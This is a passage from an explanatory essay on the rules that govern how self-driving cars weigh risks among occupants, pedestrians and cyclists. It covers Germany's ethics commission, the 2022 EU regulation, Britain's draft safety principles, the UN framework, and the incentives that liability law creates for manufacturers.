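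The fifth model, GPT-4, varied more. The researchers estimated that its odds of saving the passengers were about nine times as high when all of them were under 30 as when none were, and about three times as high when all were women as when none were.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so these results can't be used to predict what a current model would choose. But they show that a model can have a strong preference between passengers and pedestrians that its developers probably never chose.

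### Germany's twenty rules

The first official answer came from Germany, where the transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which first met a week before von Hugo's interview appeared. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, the president of Germany's largest motoring club and the head of its consumer federation. Managers from Daimler and Volkswagen were also members, so Daimler helped write the rules it was promising to follow. No member came from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians.

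The commission held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts and rode in experimental cars. Its account of this work mentions no survey or citizens' panel. One of its 20 rules entitles the public to information about the technology, but not to a say in how it works.

Under the commission's rules, cars must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. People who help create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The commission drew on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments.

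The commission thought manufacturers might be justified in programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. But it also refused to let cars offset one life against several in an emergency. It is hard to see how a car could respect both positions, since manufacturers also program its emergency behavior in advance. Where several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but its members couldn't fully agree and asked for more research.

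The permission to reduce casualties also requires that the program lower everyone's risk equally. Suppose a program cuts pedestrians' yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6 but raises occupants' risk from 5 to 6. If the two groups are the same size, the program saves lives but fails the condition.

The commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice herself for others, but that a car may not sacrifice uninvolved people. In the case of the fallen boulder, this means the car can't swerve onto the pavement to save its occupant. The brake failure case is less clear. If the five pedestrians on the crossing count as uninvolved, the car must hit the barrier, which seems to force the occupant to make a sacrifice the commission said she doesn't owe. It is even harder to decide whether a cyclist in traffic counts as uninvolved.

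Awad and colleagues compared the German rules with the Moral Machine results. The public agrees with the rules that people come before animals, and strongly supports saving the larger number, a question the rules leave open. They conflict over age, because the commission rejected the preference for saving children on principle. But the commission may have been closer to public opinion than the Moral Machine suggests, since many people choose equal treatment when a survey includes that option.

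In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the ethical rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, parliament added the ban on weighing people by personal features to road traffic law.

### A European limit on occupant priority

In 2020, an expert group that Bonnefon chaired gave the European Commission non-binding advice to pay more attention to how self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic. The group wanted the cars to drive more cautiously around cyclists and pedestrians, to make up for their greater vulnerability. It thought a car's behaviour in a dilemma could be acceptable if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in everyday driving.

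The binding rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for defined areas, fixed routes and automated parking. As adopted, it bans weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also states that the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside.

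The second clause rules out the self-protective car, and therefore any setting of the ethical knob above 0.5. It still allows a car to put people outside it first. Nyholm suggested much the same one-sided limit.

However, both clauses appear in the part of the regulation about emergencies. In normal traffic, cars must keep "appropriate distances" from other road users and give human life the highest priority. A car that gave its occupant's safety twice as much weight as that of a cyclist it was passing might therefore break no explicit rule, although the same weighting would be illegal in an emergency.

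The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk doesn't close this gap, because it compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with the risk from a human-driven vehicle. Suppose human drivers injure 10 occupants and 10 other people over a certain distance. If self-driving cars injured 4 occupants and 12 other people over the same distance, total injuries would fall from 20 to 16 and the risk would not count as unreasonable, even though people outside the cars were worse off.

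The preamble cites a technical committee's opinion and mentions no survey. The ban on weighing personal characteristics overrides any public preference for saving children, while the clause on occupants roughly matches the public's near-even split. Cars must also obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026 added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on the number of vehicles that could be approved.

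### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has consulted the public more than Germany or the European Union did, though mostly about how safe the cars should be. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide which cars may drive themselves. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and invited anyone, expert or not, to comment. The consultation was due to close on 9 September. The statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

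The Department for Transport had also commissioned six public workshops on the standard in three places. Participants moderately supported it, and did so more strongly when they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, but many found its wording ambiguous. A separate study by DG Cities found that a stricter standard could significantly increase public support for the cars. The government still proposed the lower standard because it expected a stricter one to delay the cars and go beyond international rules.

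The government also asked about fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and most who answered favoured a principle on it. Under the draft, cars should now minimise risk to occupants and other road users alike, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". In the accompanying explanation, the government goes further and says that overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. If injuries to cyclists rose by 3% while everyone else's halved, the result would conflict with the explanation, but a manufacturer could argue that it complied with the draft because 3% was not disproportionate.

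An instruction to minimise everybody's risk also doesn't help when one person's risk can fall only if another's rises. A car with a cyclist on one side and a truck on the other can drive almost anywhere in the lane and still comply with the instruction. The draft therefore mostly leaves the manufacturer to decide how to balance the risk to occupants against the risk to others.

The draft differs from the German rules on age by saying that cars should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, because they are more at risk. This is compatible with a ban on ranking people. A car that slows down near a child uses age to judge risk and delays other people by a few seconds, whereas steering away from her into a pensioner would treat age as a measure of what a life is worth.

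The draft also covers values that enter through data. When a manufacturer uses recordings of human drivers to show that its car is safe, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which would exclude many drivers who pass too close to cyclists.

### The United Nations, China and the United States

The UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted its global framework on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation for driverless systems is due to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers must give evidence about risk and show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

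Proposed guidance on that standard, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they applied the standard and accounted for national differences. It contains no presumption that any one method is better, so one company could give an occupant more weight than another does, and both could write satisfactory explanations.

The forum also prepared a global technical regulation, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the car aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

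The first of these requirements favours staying in lane, because a car that swerves into a bystander has plainly caused a collision, while one that brakes and hits somebody who ran into the road arguably has not. The second does not specify whose injuries determine how severe a collision is. Hitting a wall may be worse for the occupant and hitting a cyclist worse for the cyclist, so the manufacturer has to decide how to compare their injuries.

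At a UN meeting in January, China's representative described a national regulation based on this draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The American representative said her country intended to publish the draft for public comment. Only governments represent the public at the UN, while carmakers have their own association there. In March, the association's representative told the forum that the industry was satisfied with the outcome.

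### What liability law rewards

The prospect of paying damages may influence the choices that the rules leave to manufacturers. The German commission expected responsibility to move from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. It wanted ordinary product liability to apply, including a duty to keep improving cars already on the road where this is possible and reasonable. It compared crash software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks.

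This gives companies a strong reason to make cars safer overall, but a weaker one to share the remaining risk fairly. If a company had to pay for everyone its cars hurt, and courts valued all victims equally, the car that was cheapest to insure would come close to minimising casualties. But in many countries, compensation for a death depends partly on what the victim would have earned. Suppose a court would award £4 million for an executive's death and £400,000 for a homeless man's. A car that minimised payouts would expose the homeless man to a 9% risk of death rather than expose the executive to a 1% risk.

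Today's cars can't tell who is an executive, and European law wouldn't let them use that information in an emergency. A company could still get a similar result by using a map to make its cars drive more cautiously in districts where claims cost more. A ban on weighing personal characteristics might not cover that.

Shared fault has a similar effect. If a court finds a pedestrian 40% responsible because she crossed illegally, the company may owe only 60% of her losses, so a car that minimised payouts would give her safety correspondingly less weight. Concern about publicity can have the opposite effect. One expert interviewed by Milford and colleagues thought saving a school bus full of children would look better than saving one person, but added that killing the one person "doesn't sound good either".

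Liability also discourages openness. A lawyer for an injured cyclist would find it much easier to build a case on a line of code that gave the occupant double weight than on a model that had learned the same behaviour from recordings. Yet the German commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to independent review. A mandatory ethics setting would reduce this conflict, because a company would risk less by publishing a weight that the law required. European product liability law already excuses a manufacturer when a defect results from complying with a legal requirement.
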